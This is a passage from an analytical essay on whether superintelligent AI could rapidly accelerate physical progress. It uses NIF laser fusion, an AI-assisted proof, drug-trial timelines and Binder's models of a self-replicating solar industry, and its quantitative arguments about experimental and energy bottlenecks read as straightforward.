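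One joule can therefore have the same effect as many when a much larger flow of energy is already present and something small controls where it goes. The designer has to find that control, and a very capable AI might find some that people have missed. It would still need measurements accurate enough to steer an unstable system, or machinery that can keep pushing a stable one.

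## Laser fusion: where calculation had to wait for experiment

Fusion fuel holds a great deal of energy that is very hard to release. When a deuterium nucleus fuses with a tritium nucleus (both are heavy forms of hydrogen), they form a helium nucleus and a neutron, which carry away 2.8 × 10⁻¹² joules in total. At that rate, 0.22 milligrams of fuel contains about 74 million joules, roughly as much as two litres of petrol.

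Both nuclei have a positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which takes temperatures of tens of millions of degrees. Heating all 0.22 milligrams of fuel to 50 million kelvin would take only about 110,000 joules, less than a six-hundredth of what the fuel could release. So the thermodynamic minimum is below zero, as it is for copper, and the obstacle is an energy barrier like the one that keeps nitrogen from reacting with hydrogen. Chemical catalysts can't lower this barrier because they act only on electrons. Hot fuel also flies apart, so it has to burn very quickly.

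### How the lasers squeeze a capsule

The United States built the National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, mainly to study nuclear weapons without exploding them. *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb et al., 2024) describes how NIF's 192 laser beams enter a hollow metal cylinder about a centimetre tall, called a *hohlraum*, and heat the inner wall until it gives off X-rays. A diamond capsule two millimetres wide hangs in the middle of the cylinder, with a layer of frozen fuel inside.

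The X-rays blast material off the outside of the capsule, which drives the rest of the shell inwards, as exhaust drives a rocket, at almost 400 kilometres per second. The fuel becomes 1,000 to 2,000 times denser, and its centre reaches about 50 million kelvin or more. If helium nuclei from the first reactions then heat the centre faster than it loses energy, the burn spreads into the colder fuel around it, which physicists call *ignition*. The US National Academy of Sciences set a simpler test, which requires the fusion energy to exceed the laser energy delivered to the target. The ratio of fusion energy to laser energy is the *target gain*.

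All sides of the shell have to arrive at the same time. The shell starts about a millimetre from the centre, and in one shot in February 2021 the hot region had a final radius of about 43 micrometres. If one side had travelled 1% slower, it would have been about 10 micrometres behind, nearly a quarter of that radius.

Small bumps are a problem too. Whenever a light fluid pushes a dense one, ripples on the boundary between them grow, which is why water won't stay on top of oil. This is the *Rayleigh–Taylor instability*. In its simplest form, ripples of wavelength *λ* on a surface that accelerates steadily over a distance *d* grow by a factor of about

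e^√(4π*d*/*λ*)

For ripples 0.1 millimetres apart and a distance of 0.8 millimetres, the growth factor is about 22,000, so a bump one nanometre high would grow to 22 micrometres. Pushing harder doesn't reduce this growth, because the acceleration cancels out of the formula. In a real capsule the ripples grow more slowly, because the X-rays keep stripping away the rippled surface.

Hiten's controllers had months to measure and correct their probe's path. A laser pulse at NIF lasts about ten nanoseconds, so the designers have to make every correction before the laser fires.

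### The predictions and the first campaign

In December 2008, Lindl, the NIF programme's chief scientist, described a clear path to ignition, with a first attempt in 2010 (*Planning for the National Ignition Campaign on NIF*). Models that physicists had developed over many years of lower-energy experiments predicted that 1.8 megajoules of laser light would be enough, according to Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?* But the independent experts in *Nuclear Weapons*, a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), thought the first attempt was unlikely to succeed.

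The laser worked very well, but by November 2011 the capsules had produced, in the best shots, only 20% of the fusion energy that the codes predicted, even after scientists had adjusted the simulations for known faults (*NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go*, Physics Today, 2011). The record was 6 × 10¹⁴ neutrons from 1.6 megajoules of laser light. Each reaction releases one neutron, so this was about 1,700 joules of fusion energy, roughly a thousandth of the laser's energy.

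The Department of Energy asked outside physicists to review the campaign in May 2012. They used a score that combines a shot's yield with how tightly it compressed the fuel, with a score of 1 for a target releasing a megajoule. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012), which summarises their findings, reports that NIF's score was stuck at 0.1. The pressure at the centre was a half to a third of what ignition required.

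The simulations were wrong in several places. To match the measured motion of the capsule, modellers had to alter the calculated X-ray drive by up to 60%, and nobody could fully explain why. A better model of how the early capsules' plastic shells responded to pressure reduced the correction to about 20%. Shell material also mixed into the fuel and cooled it at lower implosion speeds than expected. Yields dropped above 300 kilometres per second, but the design called for 370.

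The reviewers worried most that the codes were not much help in choosing the next experiments. The campaign ended that September without ignition. An official told Physics Today that the schedule had wrongly assumed the codes would be a good guide (*NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition*, 2012).

### What spoiled the implosions

A 2016 study by Daniel Clark and colleagues, reproduced in part in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023), simulated some of these shots in much more detail. For a shot in March 2012, Clark's team added one flaw at a time to a perfect implosion. Uneven X-rays cut the yield 8-fold, and roughness on the capsule's surface cut it 5-fold. The worst flaw was the "tent", the very thin plastic film that holds the capsule in place, which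 cut it 15-fold. In a three-dimensional simulation with every flaw included, the yield fell 50-fold, to 6.0 × 10¹⁴ neutrons. The real shot produced 4.2 × 10¹⁴.

In a September 2013 shot with a different laser pulse, the order was reversed. The tent cut the yield 5-fold, and uneven X-rays cut it 20-fold.

The tent is the strongest case for thinking that someone could have worked this out before 2010. Engineers knew it was there and how thick it was, so a designer who suspected it mattered and had enough computing power could have simulated its effect. But Clark's version of the March 2012 shot without the flaws would still have released only about 93,000 joules, so the flaws don't account for the whole shortfall.

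The error in the X-ray drive would have been much harder to find by calculation. Quantum mechanics determines, in principle, how hot, dense matter absorbs light and resists pressure, but no computer can solve the equations for so many particles, so modellers use approximations that they check against measurements. The physicist Brian Spears says in *Cognitive Simulation* (2022), an article in Livermore's magazine *S&TR*, that the models have shortcomings and that scientists use each experiment to correct them.

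### Ten more years

By 2016, the officials in charge were asking whether NIF could ignite at all in its existing form, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Progress came in steps, starting with a new pulse shape that made the implosion more stable. Diamond capsules and less gas in the hohlraum allowed shorter pulses and a rounder implosion. Larger capsules then absorbed more of the X-rays. In AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026), Lindl also credits better knowledge of what was degrading the shots. The article also lists three-dimensional simulations, new instruments and better-made capsules.

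In August 2021, NIF used 1.89 megajoules of laser light to release about 1.3 megajoules of fusion energy. Its laser had already delivered 1.86 megajoules by the spring of 2012. So for nine years NIF had almost all the laser energy this result required, but it lacked suitable capsules and the knowledge of how to use that energy.

When the team tried to repeat the shot, the yields were lower. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues report that in five similar implosions, leftover asymmetry and mixing could reduce the yield by factors of about two to five. Tiny pits in a capsule, specks of debris or slightly uneven walls were enough to cause these problems. The team therefore looked for a design that would tolerate such flaws. Simulations favoured a capsule 7% thicker, driven by 8% more laser energy.

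The first test of that design, in September 2022, released 1.2 megajoules, and the hot region came out flattened. The designers adjusted their simulation to match this result. It then indicated that correcting the shape could raise the yield at least 2.5-fold, to about 3 megajoules. On 5 December 2022, they tried the correction and got 3.15:

| Energy in the December 2022 shot | Megajoules |
|---|---|
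| Electricity from the grid | about 300 |
| Laser light delivered to the target | 2.05 |
| Absorbed by the capsule | about 0.26 |
| Delivered to the fuel | about 0.018 |
| Released by fusion | 3.15 |
| Available if all the fuel had fused | 74 |

The target's gain was 1.5, but the fusion energy was only about 1% of the electricity that Livermore said the laser drew. Most of the loss is in the laser, which turns less than 1% of its electricity into light on the target. More efficient lasers exist, but a power plant with a 10%-efficient laser and a generator that turned 40% of the fusion energy into electricity would still need a gain of 25 just to run itself.

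### Results to 2026

The record then rose to 5.2 megajoules in February 2024 and 8.6 in April 2025. The second record came from a change inside the capsule wall. Designers add a little tungsten to the diamond to keep stray X-rays from heating the fuel too early. They used to put it in a layer with sharp edges, and simulations indicated that the edges caused instabilities. *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the new version, in which the tungsten concentration rises and falls gradually. Two shots with the new capsules released up to 2.2 times as much energy as the closest comparable shot with the old ones.

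The April 2025 shot released about 5,000 times as much fusion energy as the record shot of September 2011, with 30% more laser light. This is the largest gain from knowledge in any of the cases so far, partly because fusion heats its own fuel, so a modest improvement near the ignition threshold greatly increases the energy released.

Repeatability has improved less. The new design released 5.0 megajoules in February 2025 and 8.6 in April. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the difference to a better-made target and better laser delivery. A shot that October released 3.6 megajoules. In February 2026, a senior manager told NIF's users that ignition shots are "never going to be easy" (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). The theory also remains incomplete. *On the degradation of hot spot performance due to mid-to-high-mode hydrodynamic instabilities* (2026) describes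 the mechanisms that spoil the hot centre as not fully understood.

### Forecasting the 2022 shot

Before the December 2022 shot, a team at Livermore used machine learning to estimate its chances of success, using a method described by Kustowski and colleagues. In their model, an implosion depends on eight quantities, such as the strength of the drive, its timing, its asymmetry and the amount of mixing. The team ran a physics simulation about 30,000 times with different values and trained a neural network to imitate it, because the next step takes about a million runs, far too many for the simulation itself.

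In that step, the team worked out which values of the eight quantities would explain the instrument readings from the August 2021 shot and its repeats. The spread of those values showed how much real shots vary. Finally, the team ran a few dozen simulations of the new design, retrained the network on them, and applied the same spread to get a range of likely yields. In Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*, team member Kelli Humbird described the result as a distribution of the things that go wrong at NIF.

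*Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model gave ignition a probability above 70% before the experiment. The laboratory's leaders saw a lower forecast a few days before the shot. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* puts that forecast at 50.2%, compared with 17.3% for the 2021 design, while Kustowski and colleagues give 48% and 7%. Humbird told Gizmodo that later changes to the model's physics moved its predictions from 50% to 70%. So about 50% seems the fairer figure for what the team knew in advance.

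A correct forecast made at roughly even odds is weak evidence for a model by itself, and Humbird said at the time that one good prediction doesn't validate a model. According to Kustowski and colleagues, later shots of the same design also matched the predictions.

This forecast was better than those of 2008 because it drew on a handful of real shots. The team could run thousands of simulations, but they had to repeat the August 2021 shot to learn how much real capsules and laser pulses vary. Gizmodo reports that the computing took over 30 million processor hours. If each processor drew 5 watts, which is a guess, the computing used as much electricity as about 1,800 shots.

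### Thinking instead of experimenting

In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an Earth of very clever people who notice the stars flickering in a code. The senders live in a larger universe that is simulating ours, and they think so slowly that years pass on Earth between short batches of data. The people use those years to work out the senders' physics and eventually outwit them. Yudkowsky suggests that a fast AI could have the same advantage over us, and would need far less evidence than human scientists do.

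The arithmetic supports him up to a point. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one possibility in a million, but scientists rarely learn a whole bit from each test. If only one of 20,000 candidate catalysts works and a chemist tests them one at a time, the first test is almost certain to fail and provides less than a thousandth of a bit. A chemist who knew enough to rule out half the remaining candidates with each test would need about 15 tests.

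An observation can rule out an idea only if it would have come out differently had the idea been true. Before 2009, nobody had imploded a capsule with more than a megajoule of laser light. If several descriptions of the X-ray drive fitted all the older data equally well, thinking longer about those data could not have shown which was right. It might have shown that the question was open and that the first target should have a wider margin for error. The human experts who advised the auditors in 2010 reached those conclusions.

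Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, took the opposite side in his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, his name for the belief that thinking alone can solve such problems. Using fusion as one example, he argued that no AI could review the existing nuclear experiments and have working fusion a day later. NIF's first campaign supports his argument, but the argument doesn't show how many experiments a better thinker would need. The last step to ignition suggests that the number can be small. After a single test in September 2022, the designers had a corrected simulation that indicated the right change.

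In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, systems too complex to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. In particle physics, for example, theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them, and he thinks a superintelligence might do little better until somebody built a bigger accelerator. He also expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits in time. For biology, he predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years, which is a large acceleration but much less than the speed of machine thought would suggest.

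NIF has run into every constraint on Amodei's list, including the human one. NIF's director reports in *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) that late funding for repairs let debris damage the laser's final optics, and that the laboratory had to limit the laser to 1.9 megajoules while engineers fixed them.

### A proof and a drug

Two events in the autumn of 2026 show the extremes. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that had stood unproved since 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that he had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It was 17 million lines long, in a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain that language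 and its library, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The mathematical problem needed no apparatus, because the truth of the hypothesis depends only on definitions that mathematicians already had. A computer can check each step of a proof as soon as the AI writes it, so the AI can make and correct a vast number of mistakes in a day, whereas NIF allows a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year.

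On 9 September, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company had found with AI. Phase 3 is the large trial that normally comes before approval. In the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

Much of that wait comes from the disease and from statistics. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about

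*n* = 16 × (*s*/*d*)²

patients in each group, where *d* is the average difference that the drug makes and *s* is the spread between patients. Suppose that after a year, treated patients have kept 100 millilitres more lung capacity than the others, with a spread of 300. The trial needs 144 patients per group. If the benefit builds up steadily, it is only 25 millilitres after three months, and a trial that short needs 2,304 per group. Finishing in a quarter of the time takes sixteen times as many patients, all of whom somebody has to find.

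A better drug would shorten the trial, as Amodei points out in his essay. If the drug preserved 200 millilitres a year, 36 patients per group would be enough to show the benefit. Safety testing is harder to shorten. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, doctors must treat about 3,000 people, and if the harm takes two years to appear, they must wait that long. An AI could predict some of those harms from what biologists already know. For the rest, it would need what the Livermore team needed: a record of how real cases differ from the model.

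### Which delays remain

Intelligence can remove most of the time people spend on analysis. The Livermore team sometimes had only two weeks before a shot to forecast its result. The laboratory has since built an AI tool that turned a designer's sketch of a capsule and a written request into thousands of simulations and a new target design. Work of this kind, which makes up nearly all of mathematics, can run as fast as the computers allow.

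The number of experiments can fall too, though nobody knows by how much. By late 2023, Kustowski and colleagues had estimated the chances of ignition for three untested designs at 74, 83 and 93%. A laboratory that always fires the most promising or most informative design will waste fewer shots. But even if an AI starting in 2012 had needed only 20 shots to reach ignition, they would have taken most of a year at a rate of about two dozen a year, plus the time to make 20 nearly flawless capsules.

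Faster experiments require a different machine. According to OKDIARIO's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser at a target*, a fusion power plant would have to fire 5 to 20 times a second. At ten shots a second, it would complete a year's worth of NIF's ignition attempts in under three seconds. With such a machine, researchers could learn by trial and error, but somebody has to build it first. Construction of NIF began in 1997, and the facility opened in 2009, seven years late.

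Livermore now plans to raise the laser's energy from 2.2 to 2.6 megajoules by adding glass to empty slots in its amplifiers. NNSA (2026), which funds NIF, approved the project in April. The laboratory's physicists calculate that the upgraded laser could release more than 30 megajoules per shot. Brunton expects it to start operating in 2032 if the project is funded, and nobody can test the calculation until then.

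## A solar industry that rebuilds itself: how fast energy can become more machines

Solar power, unlike fusion, already works, and a solar farm can supply the electricity to build another. How fast an industry could grow this way depends on its *energy payback time*, which is how long a system must run to produce the energy used to build it. Today's large solar farms take about a year. Damon Binder, who compared 123 materials with their thermodynamic minimums, has designed a solar power system that would take about ten days.

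### Why payback time limits growth

Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so its payback time is ten days. If all the electricity goes into making panels, a large fleet grows by a tenth of its size each day. The new panels start contributing at once, so the fleet doubles in about seven days instead of ten. In general, if *T* is the payback time,

growth rate ≤ 1/*T*

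and the shortest possible doubling time is *T* ln 2, or about 0.69 *T*.

Free robots and instant factories would not change this limit, because each new panel would still need 100 megajoules. An economy can exceed the limit for a while by burning coal or another store of energy it didn't have to make. It will fall short of the limit if it uses any of its electricity for something other than growth, as every real economy does.

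### Doubling every year with today's methods

Industry needs more than energy to grow, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses input-output tables to estimate how fast existing industry could copy itself if robots and AI did all the work. In these tables, the US government records what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry uses. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest growth that such a system can sustain if it reinvests everything.

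Suppose a factory has $1 million of equipment and makes $1.2 million of machinery a year. In that year it uses $500,000 of materials, and $100,000 of its equipment wears out. That leaves $600,000 for new equipment, so the factory can grow by 60% a year if its labour is free. Von Neumann's method does this calculation for all the industries together and finds the mix in which each grows just fast enough to supply the rest.

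Binder then adds the complications one at a time. In these results, factories run day and night with normal stops for maintenance:

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays of 1 month for equipment and 6 for buildings | 0.59 | 14 months |
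| Some output consumed instead of reinvested | 0.32 | 26 months |

A robot that costs $30,000 and does $260,000 of work a year pays for itself in about six weeks. The economy takes much longer to double because it also has to copy its factories, machine tools and power stations. Robots and data centres together make up only about 2% of its output. If both cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row would rise from 11 months to 18.

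This calculation assumes no new technology apart from the AI and robots. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that equipment can be cheaper and shorter-lived, and that each industry can use the cheapest method found in American tables going back to 1947. Binder's central estimate for the doubling time then falls to four to eight months.

Today's economy could not grow at that rate immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that total production would take several years to double after the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

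Fuel would become a problem soon afterwards. Building an economy four times as large with present methods would use up most of the world's oil reserves, and burning enough coal to replace the oil would do enormous damage to the climate. Switching to electricity from today's kind of solar farm would make power generation the slowest part of the economy, so a faster way to build solar power matters a great deal. The power sector would need 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own equipment, compared with 29 days for makers of machine tools.

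### Fruit flies, rats and their food

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Forethought calls a rough research note, reached a similar starting point by cruder methods. American manufacturing produces value each year equal to about half of its physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Better management by AI could shorten this. The second method estimates how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year would take five months, but building new factories in a hurry would raise this to one or two years, and cheap AI labour would bring it back down. Both methods end up at about a year or less.

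It also expects growth to speed up. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a few times. If robots follow the same pattern, their numbers will double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. For example, if the growth rate doubles after every three doublings and the doubling time starts at one year, the first three doublings take three years and the next three take a year and a half. If this pattern continued, the whole series would finish within six years.

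The doubling time can't fall all the way to zero, so Forethought looks to biology for a limit. Bacteria double faster than any animal but may be too simple to rebuild an economy. Fruit flies have brains, and their numbers can double in days. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, take about six weeks. Forethought concludes that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. In its quick extrapolation, the doubling time falls below a day before the Earth runs out of room for robots.

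Shortening the doubling time from one year to one day takes eight or nine halvings. If the number of robots must double three times for each halving, a million robots will have become about 50 trillion. At one kilowatt each, they would need 50 petawatts (a petawatt is 10¹⁵ watts), about 2,500 times the world's present energy use. If the number had to double only once for each halving, there would be fewer than 400 million robots, and power would not be a problem. The extrapolation therefore depends heavily on how fast robots get cheaper.

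The animals are a weak guide to the limit because they don't build their own energy supply. A fruit fly eats fruit that a tree spent months making. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that a solar-powered factory has to collect enough energy to make the panels for its successor. Green algae and some bacteria live directly on sunlight, and the fastest double every couple of hours. But they can't generate electricity, hold up a large structure or send energy over long distances.

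### A solar farm made of plastic film

Binder's design keeps the kinds of material that industry uses now but tries to use as little of each as possible. Its plastic-film panel weighs about a hundredth as much as a normal glass-covered one. Machines would unroll it on the ground and fix it in place with steel staples. Two layers of *perovskite*, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly, would generate the electricity, the upper one from visible light and the lower one from near-infrared. Each layer is half a micrometre thick, which is enough to absorb about 99% of the light it can use.

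Most of the energy used to make the panel goes into protecting those layers. The plastic sheets account for nearly half of it, and thin coatings of aluminium oxide that keep out water account for another 29%. A panel built to last 25 years would need much more protection, but Binder requires it to last only one year. At a sunny site, where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night, a 25% efficient panel would deliver about 40 watts per square metre after losses from dust and heat.

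Copper cables gather the current from each hectare of panels, and a converter raises the voltage. For long distances, the design uses aluminium lines on steel towers at 500,000 volts above and below ground voltage. A higher voltage allows less current and thinner wire, but requires taller towers to keep the wire clear of the ground. For a distance of 1,000 kilometres, the panels take about five days to generate the energy needed to build the line and its towers alone.

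Equipment that stores power for the night is harder to build with little energy. A material can hold only so much energy before its chemical bonds break, and the strength of those bonds also largely determines how much energy it takes to make the material. A battery therefore usually takes several times as much energy to build as it can hold. Binder gets around this by using iron ore, which takes almost no energy to obtain. Charging an *iron-air battery* turns iron oxide into metallic iron, and letting the iron rust again releases electricity. Only about 55% of the electricity comes back out, compared with 85 to 90% for lithium-ion batteries, but lithium-ion batteries contain about ten times as much manufactured material per joule stored.

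Storage can even save energy overall if the power has to travel far. Without it, the line carries nothing at night and a large current at noon. Losses grow with the square of the current, so keeping them equally low takes about 2.5 times as much conductor as a steady flow would. At the panels themselves, a system without storage pays back in 1.7 days, and one with storage in 4.3. At 1,000 kilometres, the system with storage is quicker:

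| Part of the system, with storage and a 1,000 km line | Payback at today's embodied energies (days) | Payback at the thermodynamic minimum (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Cables, converters and transmission | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Batteries | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Whole system | 10.4 | 3.4 |

The figures in the right-hand column are for the same design, and no advance in chemistry or metallurgy could improve on them with these amounts of material. Payback also depends heavily on distance. With a 3,000-kilometre line, it rises to 28 days at today's embodied energies.

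### From ten days to sixteen

A payback time of 10.4 days would let the system double in 7.2 days if its materials appeared instantly and its factories took no energy to build. Binder removes these assumptions one by one.

Materials take time to process, so the energy used to make an aluminium wire brings no return until the wire carries power. In a growing economy, that energy could have been used to build panels in the meantime. If the economy grows at a rate *λ* per day, energy spent *ℓ* days before the system starts up counts e^(*λℓ*) times as much as energy spent at startup. The average delay in this design is 2.4 days. Refining copper and nickel takes a week, but those metals account for only about 4% of the energy. Most of the energy is spent a day or two before startup, partly because new panels produce nothing until sunrise. These delays raise the shortest doubling time from 7.2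 days to 8.7.

The energy used to build factories matters more. Making a kilogram of aluminium takes 76 megajoules, and building Binder's one-year smelting cell adds only 3.2 megajoules per kilogram if the cell runs for its full year. But if the number of cells doubles every 13 days, most of them are new, and the average cell has been running for 19 days. Spreading the energy used to build a cell over 19 days of output adds 63 megajoules per kilogram, nearly as much as making the metal.

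To include this for every process, Binder calculates a *breakeven time*, which is how long a factory must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. Multiplying this by the payback time of the factory's product gives the factory's weight in the total:

| Process | Payback time of its product (days) | Breakeven time of the factory (days) | The two multiplied (days²) |
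|---|---|---|---|
| Smelting aluminium | 2.97 | 16 | 46 |
| Making transmission towers | 0.37 | 78 | 29 |
| Making silicon power switches | 0.12 | 151 | 17 |
| Smelting and refining copper | 0.38 | 21 | 8 |
| Everything else | 6.6 | – | 54 |
| Total | 10.4 | – | 154 |

The fastest growth rate then satisfies

*λT*₀ + *λ*²*K* = 1

where *T*₀ is 10.4 days and *K* is 154 days². The first term is the share of the system's output that goes directly into new panels, lines and batteries. The second is the share that goes into factories. It contains *λ* twice because faster growth requires more factories and also leaves each one less time to repay its energy. Solving for *λ* gives

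*λ* = (−*T*₀ + √(*T*₀² + 4*K*)) / 2*K*

or 0.054 per day, which means doubling in 13 days. At that rate, 56% of the energy goes into the power system and 44% into factories.

Finally, Binder puts the delays back in and adds the time to build the factories. Most factories take two or three weeks. The hottest need up to five weeks because their brick linings would crack if heated too quickly. The shortest doubling time is then 16 days.

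Transport between factories could lengthen the doubling time. But even if it delays materials by twelve days at every step between the mine and the finished system, the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, whether or not the design includes storage or a long transmission line.

### What better design saves

Cutting energy payback time from a year to ten days would be a large gain from better knowledge. The gain comes from using less material, so it doesn't require industry to make each kilogram of plastic or metal more efficiently. A designer who knows exactly which loads, voltages and weather a part must survive can leave out material it doesn't need.

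If better chemistry cut the energy used by every process in the power system to the thermodynamic minimum, but the factories still took as much energy to build, *T*₀ would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4 while *K* stayed at 154. The doubling time before delays would fall only from 13 days to about 10, so a very intelligent engineer would do better to work on lighter factories as well.

Short lifetimes also waste less energy than one might expect. Replacing the whole system every year would take about 3% of its output, plus whatever the factories need. By comparison, a solar farm that lasts 25 years and takes one year to generate the energy used to build it uses 4% of its lifetime output to replace itself. Long lifetimes make sense today partly because installing panels takes expensive human labour. Robots could make short lifetimes the better choice, but somebody would have to collect and recycle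 an enormous amount of plastic film.

AI could also save time by coordinating the work so that each material arrives just as the next factory needs it. But software can't make brick linings warm up safely in an hour or shorten the wait for sunrise.

### Untried parts and scarce elements

Nobody has built this system. Laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have reached an efficiency of 28%, so 25% for a whole panel is ambitious but believable. It is less certain that a panel would last a year outdoors, because water and ultraviolet light damage perovskites. The battery's carbon-based catalyst has run for only hundreds of hours, far short of the 8,760 in a year. Binder's fallback is a simpler catalyst that would lower the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%.

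Panels that failed after three months would barely slow a fast-growing industry. If the number of panels doubles every 16 days, only about 2% of them are more than three months old. But such early failures would be a serious problem once growth stopped. The panels also account for less than a fifth of the payback time, so making them twice as heavy would add less than two days. Most of the energy goes into wires, towers and converters, which use much better-tested technology.

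Some elements would run short quickly. Supplying 18 terawatts, close to the world's present energy use, would require about 60,000 tonnes of caesium and 1.6 million tonnes of iodine. Supplying 100 terawatts would require more of each than known reserves contain. An industry that doubled every 16 days would grow from 18 terawatts to 100 in about 40 days.

Seawater contains far more iodine than the panels could use, although extracting it would take more energy. Caesium might be harder to find, but Binder thinks designers could do without it. Tin reserves would run out before the industry reached one petawatt. Copper would last longer, and aluminium could replace it in many uses. An AI that is good at finding substitutes would be valuable if it could test them quickly enough.

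Mining speed could become a problem long before the size of the reserves does. Eighteen terawatts of Binder's system contain 16 million tonnes of copper, about eight months of the world's current output. To produce that much in 16 days, the world would need sixteen times as many mines and smelters as it has now. These mines and smelters would have to double along with everything else, in places where the ore is good.

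### Factories, chips and the slowest task

The construction times are also far shorter than anything builders have achieved. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, built in 168 days, as an example of very fast construction, and most factories take one to two years. If every factory in the solar industry took 168 days to build, Binder's method would give a doubling time of about a month instead of 16 days, which doesn't change the conclusion much.

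Binder had the AI model Claude design the lightest workable version of each factory and estimate how long it would take to build. Most of the designs had breakeven times at least a sixth as long as the average for a similar American industry today, and two had longer breakeven times than the average. The exception is a fleet of delivery vehicles, whose breakeven time is about a nineteenth of the present trucking industry's because the vehicles would run day and night. If every factory needed as much equipment as today's factories do, the doubling time before delays would rise from 13 days to 32. So even if Claude's designs are too optimistic, energy alone would still allow the system to double about once a month.

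Computer chips are a more serious concern. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that the main obstacle to rapid growth might be doubling production of the most advanced chips every year, since they require a very complex industry with long delays. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chip-making equipment is a small part of all the equipment in a growing economy, so the economy can compensate for long delays by building more of it. He added that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck inside a larger industry might not show up in the tables.

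His answer works if money and materials limit chip production, but less well if the limit is know-how that only a few companies have, which was Timothy B. Lee's worry about AI running without people. The solar power system's converters need only silicon power switches, which are much simpler than AI chips. But the robots that build the system need advanced chips, and Binder accepts in his study of the solar industry that robots, vehicles and chips could limit growth more than energy does.

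The 16 days are therefore a limit on one sector. An economy that depended on this power system could not keep doubling faster than that, but it could easily be slower. By Binder's figures for present technology, the slowest single sector in an automated economy that still used fossil fuels, oil and gas, would allow a doubling time of 28 days. The whole economy would take seven months, because every sector has to supply all the others as well as itself. Even if energy were entirely free, doubling would still take five and a half months.

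Economists have a more general reason to expect slower growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that *weak links* restrain explosive growth. If production needs many different tasks and machines improve quickly at only some of them, the others come to limit total output. Binder responds that workers freed from automated tasks could move to the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he says, production could grow twentyfold before needing more workers.

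Twentyfold growth takes a little over four doublings, which is about four years at one doubling a year or ten weeks at one every 16 days. Binder expects that AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks by then. Four years might well be enough, but ten weeks seems short for any task that takes long experiments to master.

### What nanotechnology could speed up

A molecular factory of the kind Drexler proposed might build panels and machines much faster than ordinary factories. Binder argues that it would still need weeks to double an energy system that stores power overnight and sends it across a country. Most of the energy needed to build his design goes into batteries and transmission. Building these atom by atom would not eliminate that energy requirement, because the batteries would depend on the same chemical bonds as ordinary ones and the wires would have the same electrical resistance.

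Nanotechnology could do much better if tiny machines used sunlight where it fell and stopped working at night, because they would need no batteries or long transmission lines. The main limit would then be the thickness of the panels, and Binder says energy alone can't rule out doubling times of several days in that case. Such an economy would have to make everything near where it is used, without a central smelter or chip factory drawing power from far away. Doubling as fast as Forethought's fruit flies is still possible under these conditions, but a doubling time of less than a day looks doubtful.

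### Waste heat on Earth

Almost all the energy that an economy uses ends up as heat. The Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it to space, so if people release much more energy, the planet warms until it radiates the extra away.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how long this would take to make the Earth uninhabitable. Their limit is a surface temperature of 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a body that warms from *T*₀ to *T*₂ radiates (*T*₂/*T*₀)⁴ times as much heat (*T*₀ here is a starting temperature, not a payback time). The extra power at the limit is therefore

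*D* = *P* × [(*T*₂/*T*₀)⁴ − 1]

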